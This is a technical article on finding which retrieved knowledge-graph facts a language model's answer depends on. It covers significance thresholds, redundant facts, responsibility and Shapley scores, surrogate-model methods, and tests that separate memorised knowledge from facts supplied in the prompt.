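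Stricter tests also need more runs before any result can pass them. The decoy test needs 719 noise removals to reach a threshold of 1 in 720, although components of the same size can share them. The shuffling test needs fewer runs. With seven answers from each prompt, the 14 answers can be split into two equal groups in 3,432 ways, so the p-value can go as low as $2/3{,}432 \approx 0.0006$ even if the real split ties with its mirror image. With six answers from each, the minimum is 0.0022, which is too high. Seven answers for the baseline and for each of the 36 removals take 259 generations, compared with 37 for a single pass.

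The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged components instead of the chance of any false alarm. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $i$-th with $0.05 \times i/36$, and flags every component up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.003 and the rest are large, Bonferroni flags two components and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

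Retesting only the flagged components takes even less computation. If 36 irrelevant components each had to pass two independent tests at 5%, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 1.8 to 0.09. But the second test is independent only if the noise is random. If deleting an irrelevant triple reliably makes the model rephrase its answer, the same thing will happen in the retest. Changing the order of the facts for the second test, in both the baseline and the altered prompt, may remove such effects.

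### Thresholds for debugging and auditing

The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose that 3 of the 36 components really matter and that the detection rates above apply:

| | Each test at 5% | Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| Needed facts found, out of 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| False alarms, out of 33 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| Share of flagged components that matter | 62% | 97% |

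If a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a miss costs $C_M$, flagging a component is worthwhile when the probability that it matters is above

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

A developer looking for the triple behind a wrong answer can check a flagged triple against its source in perhaps five minutes, while missing the triple responsible might waste two hours. The formula gives $5/125$, or 4%, so the developer should flag any triple with even a small chance of mattering. The uncorrected list suits this case, and a threshold below the 95th percentile might be better.

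The threshold is different for an auditor who states in a report that a loan refusal depended on a particular record. If a false statement is nine times as harmful as an omission, the formula gives a threshold of 90%. Flags in the uncorrected list are correct only 62% of the time on average, so they don't meet it, but flags in the corrected list do.

In some audits, the dangerous mistake is missing a fact the answer depends on. If a bank has to show that its system did not use an applicant's nationality, for example, the auditor should use a low threshold and many repeats, and follow up on anything flagged. The auditor should also set the threshold before seeing the scores. Otherwise they could choose whichever value gives the list they prefer.

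Because readers will weigh errors differently, an explanation should include the raw scores, the noise floor, and the range of thresholds over which each verdict holds, as well as the verdicts themselves. In Question 2, the component with a raw score of 0.30 is important at any normalised threshold below 0.375 and unimportant above it, so its failure at 0.5 depends on the choice of threshold. Li and colleagues give only one threshold for importance, 0.5, and separately use the same value for the relevance labels they compare against.

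The report should name the service and settings as well as the model, because the noise floor can depend on them. In Suzuki's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5's output at temperature 0 varied on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only two through Amazon's.

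## Redundant and interacting facts

Removing facts one at a time fails when facts can substitute for each other. In the Zelvorin example, the answer "Turku" needs Triple A ("made by") and either B ("based in") or C ("head office in"), so B and C each score 0 although removing both changes the answer. A better threshold or more repeats won't help, because both zeros are accurate. They measure the effect of removing each fact alone, which is narrower than what most readers of an explanation have in mind.

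Li and colleagues remove one component at a time, so their edge scores have this problem. Merging duplicates doesn't solve it, because their procedure merges entities, while B and C are two relations between the same pair of entities. Balanos and colleagues remove nodes or sub-paths, which is a limited form of joint removal.

Facts that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. If C had never been in the graph, the answer would need both A and B, and each would score 1. The scores would add up to 2 although there was only one answer to lose. (Interactions like this may be one reason why Slany and colleagues' scores didn't add up.)

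Detecting either kind of interaction requires removing triples together, and there are several ways to summarise the results. In the calculations below, $v(T)$ is 1 if the model answers "Turku" from the set of triples $T$, and 0 otherwise. Triple D ("treats asthma") never affects the answer and scores 0 on every method, so the calculations need only the eight subsets of A, B and C. Of these, only {A, B, C}, {A, B} and {A, C} give "Turku".

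### Searching for minimal sets

The most direct method is to look for the minimal necessary sets, starting with the smallest removals:

1. Remove each triple on its own. Only A changes the answer, so {A} is a minimal necessary set.
2. Remove each pair that doesn't include A, since a larger set containing A can't be minimal. Of {B, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}, only {B, C} changes the answer.
3. Remove each group of three that contains neither {A} nor {B, C}. There are none, so the search is complete.

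This takes seven removals instead of the 15 that are possible with four triples. The result shows that the answer changes only if A is removed or if B and C are both removed. Someone correcting an outdated address needs to know this, because fixing B alone would leave the old address in C.

*Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) studies Datalog, a rule-based query language in which a query can ask whether any path of edges leads from one node to another. For such a query, the minimal sufficient sets are the paths that visit no node twice, and the smallest necessary set is the smallest set of edges whose removal breaks every path.

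One example in the paper has five edges: s→a, a→t, s→b, b→t and a→b. Three paths lead from s to t, and no edge is on all three. Removing one edge at a time would therefore give every edge a score of 0, as if the answer depended on nothing in the graph. Removing s→a and b→t together breaks all three paths.

### Responsibility

Database researchers developed a way to score individual facts in this situation. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, call a fact a counterfactual cause if removing it alone removes a result from a query's answers. It is an actual cause if removing it has that effect once certain other facts are gone. Those other facts form a contingency set $\Gamma$, and removing them must not remove the result by itself. The responsibility of a fact $t$ is

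$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{1 + \min_\Gamma |\Gamma|}$$

where the minimum is over all contingency sets for $t$. A fact that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

Triple A is decisive without any other triple being removed, so its smallest contingency set is empty and its responsibility is $1/(1+0) = 1$. B becomes decisive once C is removed, so its smallest contingency set is {C} and its responsibility is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. By the same reasoning, C also has a responsibility of 1/2. In the five-edge graph, s→a has a responsibility of 1/2, while a→b has 1/3 because it becomes decisive only after both a→t and s→b are removed.

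Meliou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a film database. A user looks up the genres of films directed by "Burton", thinking of Tim Burton, and is surprised to find "Musical" on the list. The film "Sweeney Todd" has a responsibility of 1/3, because it would become decisive after two other directors, David and Humphrey Burton, were removed. Humphrey Burton's "Manon Lescaut" has a responsibility of 1/5, because four other facts would have to be removed first. The three directors also have a responsibility of 1/3, so the user can see from the ranking that the surname was ambiguous.

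Responsibility measures how many backup facts must be removed before removing a given fact changes the answer. It doesn't identify those backups. Responsibilities also aren't shares of the credit, so they don't have to add up to 1. In the Zelvorin example they add up to 2.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, from game theory, do divide the credit. One way to picture this is to add the triples to an empty prompt in a random order and credit whichever one changes the answer to "Turku".

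| Order of adding | Triple that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The general formula for fact $i$ among $n$ facts averages its effect over the sets that might come before it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq S \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

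Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one, which is 1 here. That makes them suitable for dividing credit, but the division can be misleading. Without C, A and B would have 1/2 each. Adding C raises A's value to 2/3 and leaves 1/3 for the two location triples together, although the answer depends on having a location as much as before.

### A linear fit

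A fourth option is to fit a simple formula to the results:

$$\hat{v} = b + w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_C x_C$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the triple is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. When the data contain all eight subsets once, the best-fitting coefficient for a triple is the average result with it minus the average result without it:

- For A, three of the four subsets with it give "Turku" and none of the four without it do, so $w_A = 3/4 - 0 = 0.75$.
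- For B, two of the four with it and one of the four without it do, so $w_B = 2/4 - 1/4 = 0.25$.
- C has the same pattern as B, so $w_C = 0.25$.

The overall average is 3/8, which makes the constant $b = 0.375 - (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25)/2 = -0.25$. The predictions are only partly right:

| Triples in the prompt | Actual result | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.75 |
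| A, C | 1 | 0.75 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 |
| B, C | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.00 |
| None | 0 | −0.25 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in the results that the formula accounts for. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.5, and the squared differences between the actual results and their average add up to 1.875, so R-squared is $1 - 0.5/1.875 = 0.73$.

Each coefficient measures how much a triple matters on average when the others are present or absent at random. B now scores above zero because C is missing half the time. But the formula cannot express "B or C", so it predicts 0.50 when both are removed, even though the answer is lost. Adding products of the variables fixes this, since $x_A x_B + x_A x_C - x_A x_B x_C$ matches all eight results. However, 36 components have 630 possible products of two variables alone.

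The methods diverge further as copies accumulate. Suppose $k$ triples state the location, and the answer needs A plus any one of them. Each location triple then scores as follows:

| Number of copies | Single removal | Responsibility | Shapley value | Linear coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With five copies, each triple's Shapley value and linear coefficient are small enough to be indistinguishable from ordinary noise. An importance threshold would probably reject all five triples, even though the answer requires at least one of them.

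### Random removals and surrogate models

Testing every subset is impossible for most real prompts, but an experimenter can test a random sample and fit a surrogate model to the results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, did this for text, usually treating each sentence as a component:

1. Generate the baseline answer from the full prompt.
2. Choose a random subset of sentences to keep, with every possible subset equally likely.
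3. Calculate the probability $p$ that the model would give the baseline answer from that subset, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This quantity, the logit, has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear formula better than a probability does.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then fit a linear formula with one coefficient per sentence. The coefficients are the importance scores.

The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that LASSO can therefore work with fewer removals than there are components, because a model often relies on only a few components. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random removals were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have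 taken 98 removals.

That example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica, was favourable because two sentences mattered and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. The effects of B and C don't add in this way. Using logits doesn't help either. If the probability of "Turku" has one value when the facts suffice and another when they don't, converting both values to logits leaves R-squared at 0.73. The LASSO penalty may also shrink the small coefficients of redundant facts to zero.

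Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measuring the drop in the answer's probability. With 32 random removals, their method did at least as well as single removal. No method can do better than single removal when only the top sentence is removed, because single removal already measures the effect of removing each sentence. Any advantage must come from removing three or five sentences, where interactions matter.

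They also checked whether the scores could predict the effects of random removals, which is a better test of a surrogate than how closely it fits its own data. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as approximating single-removal scores. That is accurate when facts don't interact, but B has a single-removal score of 0 and a linear coefficient of 0.25.

### KG-SMILE

In their KG-SMILE method, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues fit a surrogate model to the answers from their 20 randomly altered graphs, weighting each run by how similar its graph is to the original. The model's coefficients determine how strongly each part of the graph is coloured in the explanation. The researchers tried both ordinary linear regression and a Bayesian version, which starts from an expectation about the coefficients and adjusts it to fit the data.

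Whether 20 runs can reveal redundancy depends on how many triples each run removes, which the paper doesn't report. To show that B and C are jointly necessary, a run has to remove both and keep A. If every triple has a 50% chance of removal, at least one of 20 runs will do this 93% of the time. If the chance is 10%, the figure falls to 17%, so most analyses would contain no evidence that the pair matters.

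The fit is suspiciously good. R-squared was at least 0.99999998 for both kinds of regression and all five similarity measures, whereas a linear formula reaches only 0.73 on the much simpler Zelvorin rule. One possible reason is that the regression had about as many coefficients as observations. A formula with 20 adjustable coefficients can normally match any 20 results, including random ones, just as a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

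The paper doesn't state the number of coefficients, but two of its figures give a clue. It also reports an adjusted R-squared, which corrects for the number of predictors $N_s$ used to fit $N_p$ runs:

$$1 - R^2_{\text{adj}} = (1 - R^2)\,\frac{N_p - 1}{N_p - N_s - 1}$$

In one comparison, R-squared was 0.99999998 and adjusted R-squared was 0.99999996, so the adjustment roughly doubled the shortfall from 1. With 20 runs, that doubling implies nine or ten predictors, though rounding allows anything from six to 12. Ten would match the number of parts into which the paper divides its diabetes graph.

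Ten predictors would guarantee a perfect fit if each run removed only one of the ten parts, because there would be at most ten different inputs. They would not guarantee one for 20 different removals. If each run removed only one part, the regression would contain no information beyond single removal, and redundant facts would still go undetected. This is a guess from rounded numbers, but fitting the formula to some of the runs and predicting the rest would test it.

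The printed weighting formula is also odd. For run $i$ it is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{C_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $C_i$ is the cosine similarity between the altered and original graphs and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. Surrogate methods usually put a distance in this position, so that runs close to the original prompt count most. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), a thesis on the same family of methods, also uses weights of this bell-curve type. Putting a similarity there reverses the effect, as these values for $\sigma = 0.5$ show:

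| Similarity to the original graph | Weight as printed | Weight using distance ($1 - C_i$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Under the printed weighting, a graph that has lost half its similarity counts about nine times as much as one that has barely changed. The printed regression also multiplies the inputs by the weights, which changes the formula itself instead of how much each run counts. The usual practice is to multiply the squared errors by the weights. Either point could be a mistake in the paper and not in the software, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the code first.

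### How much redundancy there is in practice

The clearest measurements of redundancy come from long documents rather than graphs. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied PDFs in which a value from a chart often reappears in the text or a summary. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark's annotators had marked. For financial reports, the rate across both samples was 54%. A language model did the labelling, and human reviewers found copies it had missed, so the true rates may be higher.

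To see how copies affect removal tests, researchers selected questions for which the marked content had a copy, and included that copy in the input. They first covered the marked location with a grey box (for a text-only model, they replaced it with a placeholder), then covered every known copy as well.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked location hidden | Still correct with all copies hidden |
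|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survived the first test and failed the second. Hiding only one location would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples are small, but every 95% confidence interval lies above 22 percentage points. Hiding random text of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the amount of hidden material doesn't explain the result.

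These percentages apply to questions chosen because they had copies, and the experiment involved no knowledge graphs. A graph might contain less repetition than a report, because identical triples from different pages can be stored once. It might also contain more, if extraction gives the same relation several names, as with B and C.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text-only model, with 128 random removals per question. When a fact had no copy, its best-ranked block of text had an average rank of 2.7. When a fact had a copy, the marked block ranked 13th and received about a third of the score. All the copies together received about as much as a single block without copies, so the method had detected the fact but split the score among the copies.

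They first find the copies, then remove them together. A model writes down the fact found at the marked location, a search finds other passages that might state it, and the model checks each one. Hiding every passage that passed the check closed 78% of the accuracy gap between hiding one location and hiding all known copies. Hiding every block that contained the same key words or numbers lowered accuracy further, but covered three times as much area.

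The same approach should work for GraphRAG. A model could group retrieved triples that state the same fact, such as B and C, and the experimenter could then remove each group as a unit. Removing every triple that mentions Turku would be equivalent to the cruder keyword method.

If the answer stays the same when either B or C is removed alone but changes when both are removed, it depended on the location. These removals can't show whether the model read the location from B, from C or from both. The model may also have memorized the location, and removing triples from the prompt doesn't affect that copy.

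### Giving duplicates no credit

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take almost the opposite approach. Their method, RISE, scores each part of the prompt by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. The unnormalised score for part $C_i$ is the conditional mutual information

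$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the model's output and $C_{\setminus i}$ is everything else in the prompt. RISE then divides each score by the total. The aim is to stop repetition from inflating importance, so that stating an instruction five times doesn't make it look five times as influential.

If two parts are exact duplicates, each provides nothing that the other doesn't, so both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage. But when the goal is to find what the answer depends on, it is the same failure as single removal. If B and C were identical, RISE would give both 0 and A all the credit.

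It also conflicts with their own example, in which two people give a traveller the same directions to a café. They write that the explanation should mainly credit the first person and give the second almost nothing, but by their proof both get nothing. Another of their results is that adding redundant material leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. That can't be true of duplicates, because B provides unique information until someone adds a copy.

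The experiments don't show a clear advantage for RISE over single removal. In a test on GPT-2 with overlapping passages, the two methods had identical results on both measures, including the standard deviations. In another test, which measured how much scores were split among duplicates (lower is better), RISE scored 0.50, better than a removal-based method (0.73) but worse than attention weights (0.29).

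RISE is useful for a different purpose, trimming long prompts. A low score means that a part can be removed if everything else stays, but not that all the low-scoring parts can be removed at once.

### Bridge nodes

*Ex-GraphRAG* provides evidence of what happens when many low-scoring parts are removed at once. It explains a kind of GraphRAG system that gives the language model the retrieved subgraph both as ordinary text and as a vector placed before the text. A graph neural network, the encoder, compresses the subgraph into this vector.

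In a standard encoder, nodes repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours, so nobody can separate their contributions afterwards. *Ex-GraphRAG* uses an encoder that processes each node separately and adds up the results. The contribution of node $j$ is

$$f(x_j)\sum_{i} \frac{1}{\#\text{dist}(j,i)}\;\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(j,i)}\right)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is a learned function of the node's own features, $\text{dist}(j,i)$ is the number of steps from $j$ to node $i$, and $\#\text{dist}(j,i)$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$. The function $\rho$ is also learned and controls how influence changes with distance. The encoder's output is a sum of these terms, so the importance scores are exact and require no removals.

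The node scores are exact only for the encoder. The language model also receives the subgraph as text, and it may ignore the encoder's vector. A node with a score near zero can still determine the answer through the text.

The pruning experiment is consistent with this. It uses a biomedical question set, with Llama 3.1 8B generating the answers, and compares the full retrieved subgraph with only its 25 highest-scoring nodes. The measure is Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's first answer is correct.

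| Retrieval | Full subgraph | Full subgraph, top 25 emphasised | Top 25 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the starting nodes | 0.285 | 0.289 | 0.257 |
| Several steps (multi-hop) | 0.293 | 0.283 | 0.212 |

Keeping only the top 25 nodes cut Hits@1 by 28% in the multi-hop setting and by 10% in the one-step setting. The paper's explanation is that the low-scoring nodes include bridges, which connect important nodes without being important themselves. For a question about drugs that act on the protein MAPK1, three proteins accounted for about 60% of the total importance in a subgraph of roughly 200 nodes. Keeping only the top ten nodes and their immediate neighbours split the graph into disconnected pieces.

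Halvor Labs is a bridge of this kind. It is neither the drug in the question nor the city in the answer, but it is the only link between them. Removing it changes the answer, so single removal detects it even if an encoder's score doesn't. If a second company also linked Zelvorin to Turku, the two bridges would be interchangeable, and single removal would miss both.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bridges, because keeping only 25 nodes also discards a lot of other text and possibly some correct answers. Removing only the bridges, or keeping 25 random nodes, would have been more informative. The paper audits one question in detail, uses one dataset and reports no error bars, so the general pattern is less certain than the large multi-hop drop might suggest.

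### The cost of testing combinations

With $n$ components there are $2^n$ subsets to test, and each takes one generation. At one generation per second, the 36 components in the question about Della's gift would take the following times:

| Removals tested | Generations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each component alone | 36 | 36 seconds |
| Every pair | 630 | 10.5 minutes |
| Every group of three | 7,140 | 2 hours |
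| Every subset | 68.7 billion | About 2,200 years |

Testing all pairs is often feasible and would find {B, C}, but it would miss a fact with three copies. Skipping sets that contain a known necessary set helps, but the number of minimal sets can still be very large. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* describes a layered graph in which $4r$ edges form $2^r$ different paths. With 36 edges, there are 512 paths, each a minimal sufficient set of ten edges.

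Responsibility can be hard to compute even when the rule that produces the answer is known. Meliou and colleagues prove that it can be computed efficiently for some database queries but is NP-hard for others, meaning that no fast general method is known. A language model is harder to analyse than a query because the experimenter can learn its rule only by running it.

Sampling gives estimates rather than exact values. Estimating Shapley values for 36 components from 100 random orders takes about 3,500 generations. The standard error for a value of 1/6 would be about 0.04, which is small enough to separate B from zero but too large to rank it reliably against a fact with a value of 0.15. Uniform random removal is also weak on long paths. If an answer needs five facts that have no substitutes, a random half of the graph has a 1 in 32 chance of containing all five. In 32 runs, there is a 36%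 chance that no run preserves the answer, and a surrogate fitted to whether the answer changed would then have no variation to fit.

Greedy search takes much less computation. The experimenter removes each component in turn and puts it back only if the answer changes. In the Zelvorin example, A stays, B goes, C stays because B is already gone, and D goes. That leaves the minimal sufficient set {A, C} after four generations. But the result depends on the order. Trying C before B would have given {A, B}, and a reader who saw only one of these sets might conclude that the missing triple was irrelevant. If some facts distract the model or contradict others, the final set may not be minimal.

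*AttriBoT* reduces the computation needed for single removal partly by using a smaller model in place of the one under study, but reports that scores become less faithful to the original model as the substitute gets smaller.

For GraphRAG, the experimenter can also use the graph to choose which combinations to try. If the answer is an entity in the subgraph, the experimenter can look for small sets of edges that cut every path between the answer and the entities in the question, then remove each set and generate the answer again. Between Zelvorin and Turku, the minimal cuts are {A} and {B, C}, so two removals would be enough to confirm both minimal necessary sets. This method would miss any fact that the model uses without following a path, such as when it answers "Turku" because no other city appears in the prompt.

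## When the model already knows the answer

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" Suppose a retriever returns the triples (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro), and the model answers "euro". The experimenter deletes the second triple, and the model still answers "euro". In the Zelvorin example, the answer stayed the same because another triple could replace the deleted one. Here no other triple gives France's currency, but the model learned it in training. Knowledge that a model can use to answer from training alone is called parametric knowledge because the model's parameters store it.

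The answer may be unchanged because the model ignored the triple and answered from memory both times, or because it read "euro" from the triple in the first run and recalled it in the second. Deletion tests whether the answer needs the triple, and in both cases it doesn't. Deletion can't show whether the model used the triple in the first run.

Whether a model answers from memory or from the graph matters when facts change. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro in January 2026. After someone updates the graph, an older model that answers from memory may still output "lev", while one that uses the updated triple will output "euro".

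Measuring probabilities instead of answers helps only a little. If deleting the triple lowers the probability of "euro" from 0.99 to 0.97, the log-probability drops by 0.02, and the drop would be equally small under both readings.

### Asking without the graph

The simplest control is to ask the question without any retrieved facts. If the model still answers "euro", the baseline answer may have come from memory. If it can't answer, the subgraph must have supplied something, and an unchanged answer after a single removal is more likely to mean that triples can substitute for each other. One attempt may not be enough, because a model can fail to recall a fact under one wording and succeed under another. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) uses three prompt formats to test whether a model knows an entity. Some experimenters, including Terrenzi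 and colleagues, then exclude the questions that the model can answer alone. The remaining results are easier to interpret, but they cover only questions for which the model needs the graph.

A model that can't answer the whole question without the graph may still be able to give one of the facts the answer depends on. Suppose the question is which currency people use in the country where an obscure chemist was born. Without the graph, the model fails because it can't give the chemist's birthplace, Hungary. But it can give Hungary's currency, the forint, so deleting the currency triple from the graph doesn't change the answer. The experimenter therefore also has to ask about each fact separately.

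A second control removes the whole subgraph and keeps the instructions the same. This measures how much the subgraph contributes under those instructions, not how well the model can answer from memory. Canedo replaced the facts in the prompt with the sentence "No facts are available." Six models averaged an F1 of 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts. The same models averaged 0.299 on the same questions when allowed to answer from memory, so the first score was low because of the instruction.

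Mixing up the two controls can make a useful graph look harmful. Canedo first compared answers given with the graph and the strict instruction to answers given without the graph and with the free instruction. The graph seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions that needed three facts and by 0.338 on questions that needed four. Canedo retracted this result after running both conditions with the strict instruction. The graph then raised F1 by 0.268 on the three-fact questions and by 0.147 on the four-fact questions, but there were only 12 four-fact questions and chance could explain their gain.

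For the same reason, a model that follows its instructions may refuse to answer after the currency triple is deleted, even though it learned about the euro in training. The word "euro" in the baseline answer may still have come from training, and the triple may only have meant that the instructions allowed the model to use it.

In Canedo's test, the model received an unrelated subgraph and was free to use its memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions it could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest, so nearly all the accuracy without relevant facts came from memory. Averaging F1 over both kinds of question would hide this difference.

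### Older models and corrupted graphs

Researchers found the same problem before GraphRAG existed. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested two models, RN and MHGRN, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each model combined a text encoder with a graph encoder that processed part of ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts. They trained the models on the original graph, froze them, and corrupted the graph in several ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two question sets.

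| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Implausible relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Implausible relations, chosen to keep accuracy high | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph encoder's output set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
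| Text-only model | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

The models could do well with some nonsensical graphs, but not all. On OpenBookQA, deleting almost the entire graph lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CommonsenseQA, the simpler corruptions lowered accuracy to about the level of the text-only model or below, while a program trained to corrupt the graph without hurting accuracy preserved about half of the graph's benefit.

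The last two rows show why the choice of control matters. On OpenBookQA, RN was 4.8 points more accurate than the text-only model. It kept 2.8 of those points when its graph encoder supplied nothing, so more than half of the advantage did not depend on the graph at test time. Training with a graph probably changed how the rest of the model handled the text. A fair test of the graph's contribution therefore runs the same trained model with an empty graph, instead of comparing it with a different model.

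### Invented entities

With invented entities such as Zelvorin, a correct answer must come from the prompt or from a lucky guess.

An experimenter can also adapt real questions. *Transforming External Knowledge into Triplets for Enhanced Retrieval in RAG of LLMs* (2026) uses versions of a Wikipedia question set that replace entities with others of the same type in both the questions and the passages. Real replacement names, unlike invented ones, can create facts that contradict what the model learned in training. Changing France to Japan throughout the Paris example, for instance, would produce a prompt in which Japan uses the euro.

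The drawback is that the experiment now shows how the model uses graph facts when it has no other source for the answer, so it no longer explains the original answer. The model may behave differently when it recognises the subject.

### Replacing a fact with a false one

Replacement keeps the original question and changes the fact. The experimenter might replace the euro triple with "(France, currency, French franc)" and see whether the answer becomes "French franc". Abbas and colleagues ran a version of this test on text passages and counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value. They edited the passages' titles as well as the text, skipped any value that also appeared in the question, and discarded answers that gave neither the original nor the false value.

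In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues edited only the text below the passage titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. Between 31% and 95% of the claims they had attributed to memory still had the original value visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this reduced the share of claims attributed to memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

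A graph has more places where the original value can remain after an edit. In the Zelvorin subgraph, changing "Turku" to "Tampere" in Triple B leaves "Turku" in Triple C. The value may also appear in an entity's description or in a passage retrieved alongside the graph. Any copy left unchanged contradicts the edited triple, and the model may take the original value from that copy rather than from its memory.

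Deletion and replacement together give more information than either alone. The table assumes that the experimenter has ruled out ordinary noise and edited every copy of the fact.

| After deletion | After replacement | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | The answer follows the false value | The answer needs the fact, and the model reads the value from the prompt. This is the strongest evidence of dependence. |
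| The answer stays the same | The answer follows the false value | The model can read the fact and gives it priority over memory, but can also answer without it. The source of the baseline answer is uncertain. |
| The answer changes | The original value remains | The value probably came from memory, but the model gives it only when the prompt covers the topic. A strict instruction could cause this, as could a broken sentence after the deletion. |
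| The answer stays the same | The original value remains | There is no sign that the answer depends on the fact. The model may still have read it and then rejected the false version. |

The second row is quite likely for the euro. The model would output "euro" without the triple and "French franc" with the false one. That would show that the graph can change the answer, which is what someone maintaining the graph needs to know, but not that the graph produced the original "euro".

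### The conflict that replacement creates

In the original prompt, the model's memory and the graph both give "euro". The false triple creates a conflict between them, so the test shows which one the model follows when they differ. A model that first answered from memory may switch to the prompt once the two conflict. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the false value in 191 of those cases. It may well have answered some of those 191 from memory in the original run.

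The test can also wrongly attribute an answer to memory, because a model may take the true fact from the prompt but not repeat an absurd replacement. This may be why Abbas and colleagues counted more claims as coming from memory when the false date was further from the true one. A plausible replacement therefore gives a better test than an extreme one.

Some models' answers flag the edited fact as doubtful. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the year 2029 from the edited passages but added that the date seemed too high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the model both questioned the edited value and gave the one from its memory. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Experimenters should record such answers separately because they show that the model used both the prompt and its memory in the same answer.

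### Five versions of the same graph

*GRACE* applies deletion and replacement to knowledge graphs. Pham and colleagues started with 6,046 questions that came with queries for Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They ran each query to find the answer and the path of triples supporting it, then extracted that path and its surroundings as a subgraph. They made four altered versions of each subgraph and kept only the 4,028 questions for which the original and all four altered versions passed their checks, giving 20,140 question-graph pairs.

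| Version | Change to the graph | Correct option for the Paris question |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Euro |
| Broken path | Remove a triple that the supporting path needs | Insufficient information |
| Similar entities | Add entities of the same type as the answer, such as the French franc as a former currency | Euro |
| Hubs | Add entities with many connections, such as Europe and the EU | Euro |
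| Replaced answer | Put the French franc in place of the euro | French franc |

All five versions use the same question and the same four answer options, in the same order. The options are the true answer, the replacement, "Insufficient information to answer" and one other wrong answer. About 84% of the questions concern timeless facts or undated past events, which a model could have learned in training.

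The table shows the percentage of correct options for systems that use the supplied graph as their source. The first system sends every question through retrieval, RAPTOR builds hierarchical summaries, and the FAICO-style system searches for connected subgraphs.

| System | Intact | Broken path | Similar entities | Hubs | Replaced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 60.9 | 54.6 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
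| RAPTOR | 62.2 | 52.6 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 40.5 |
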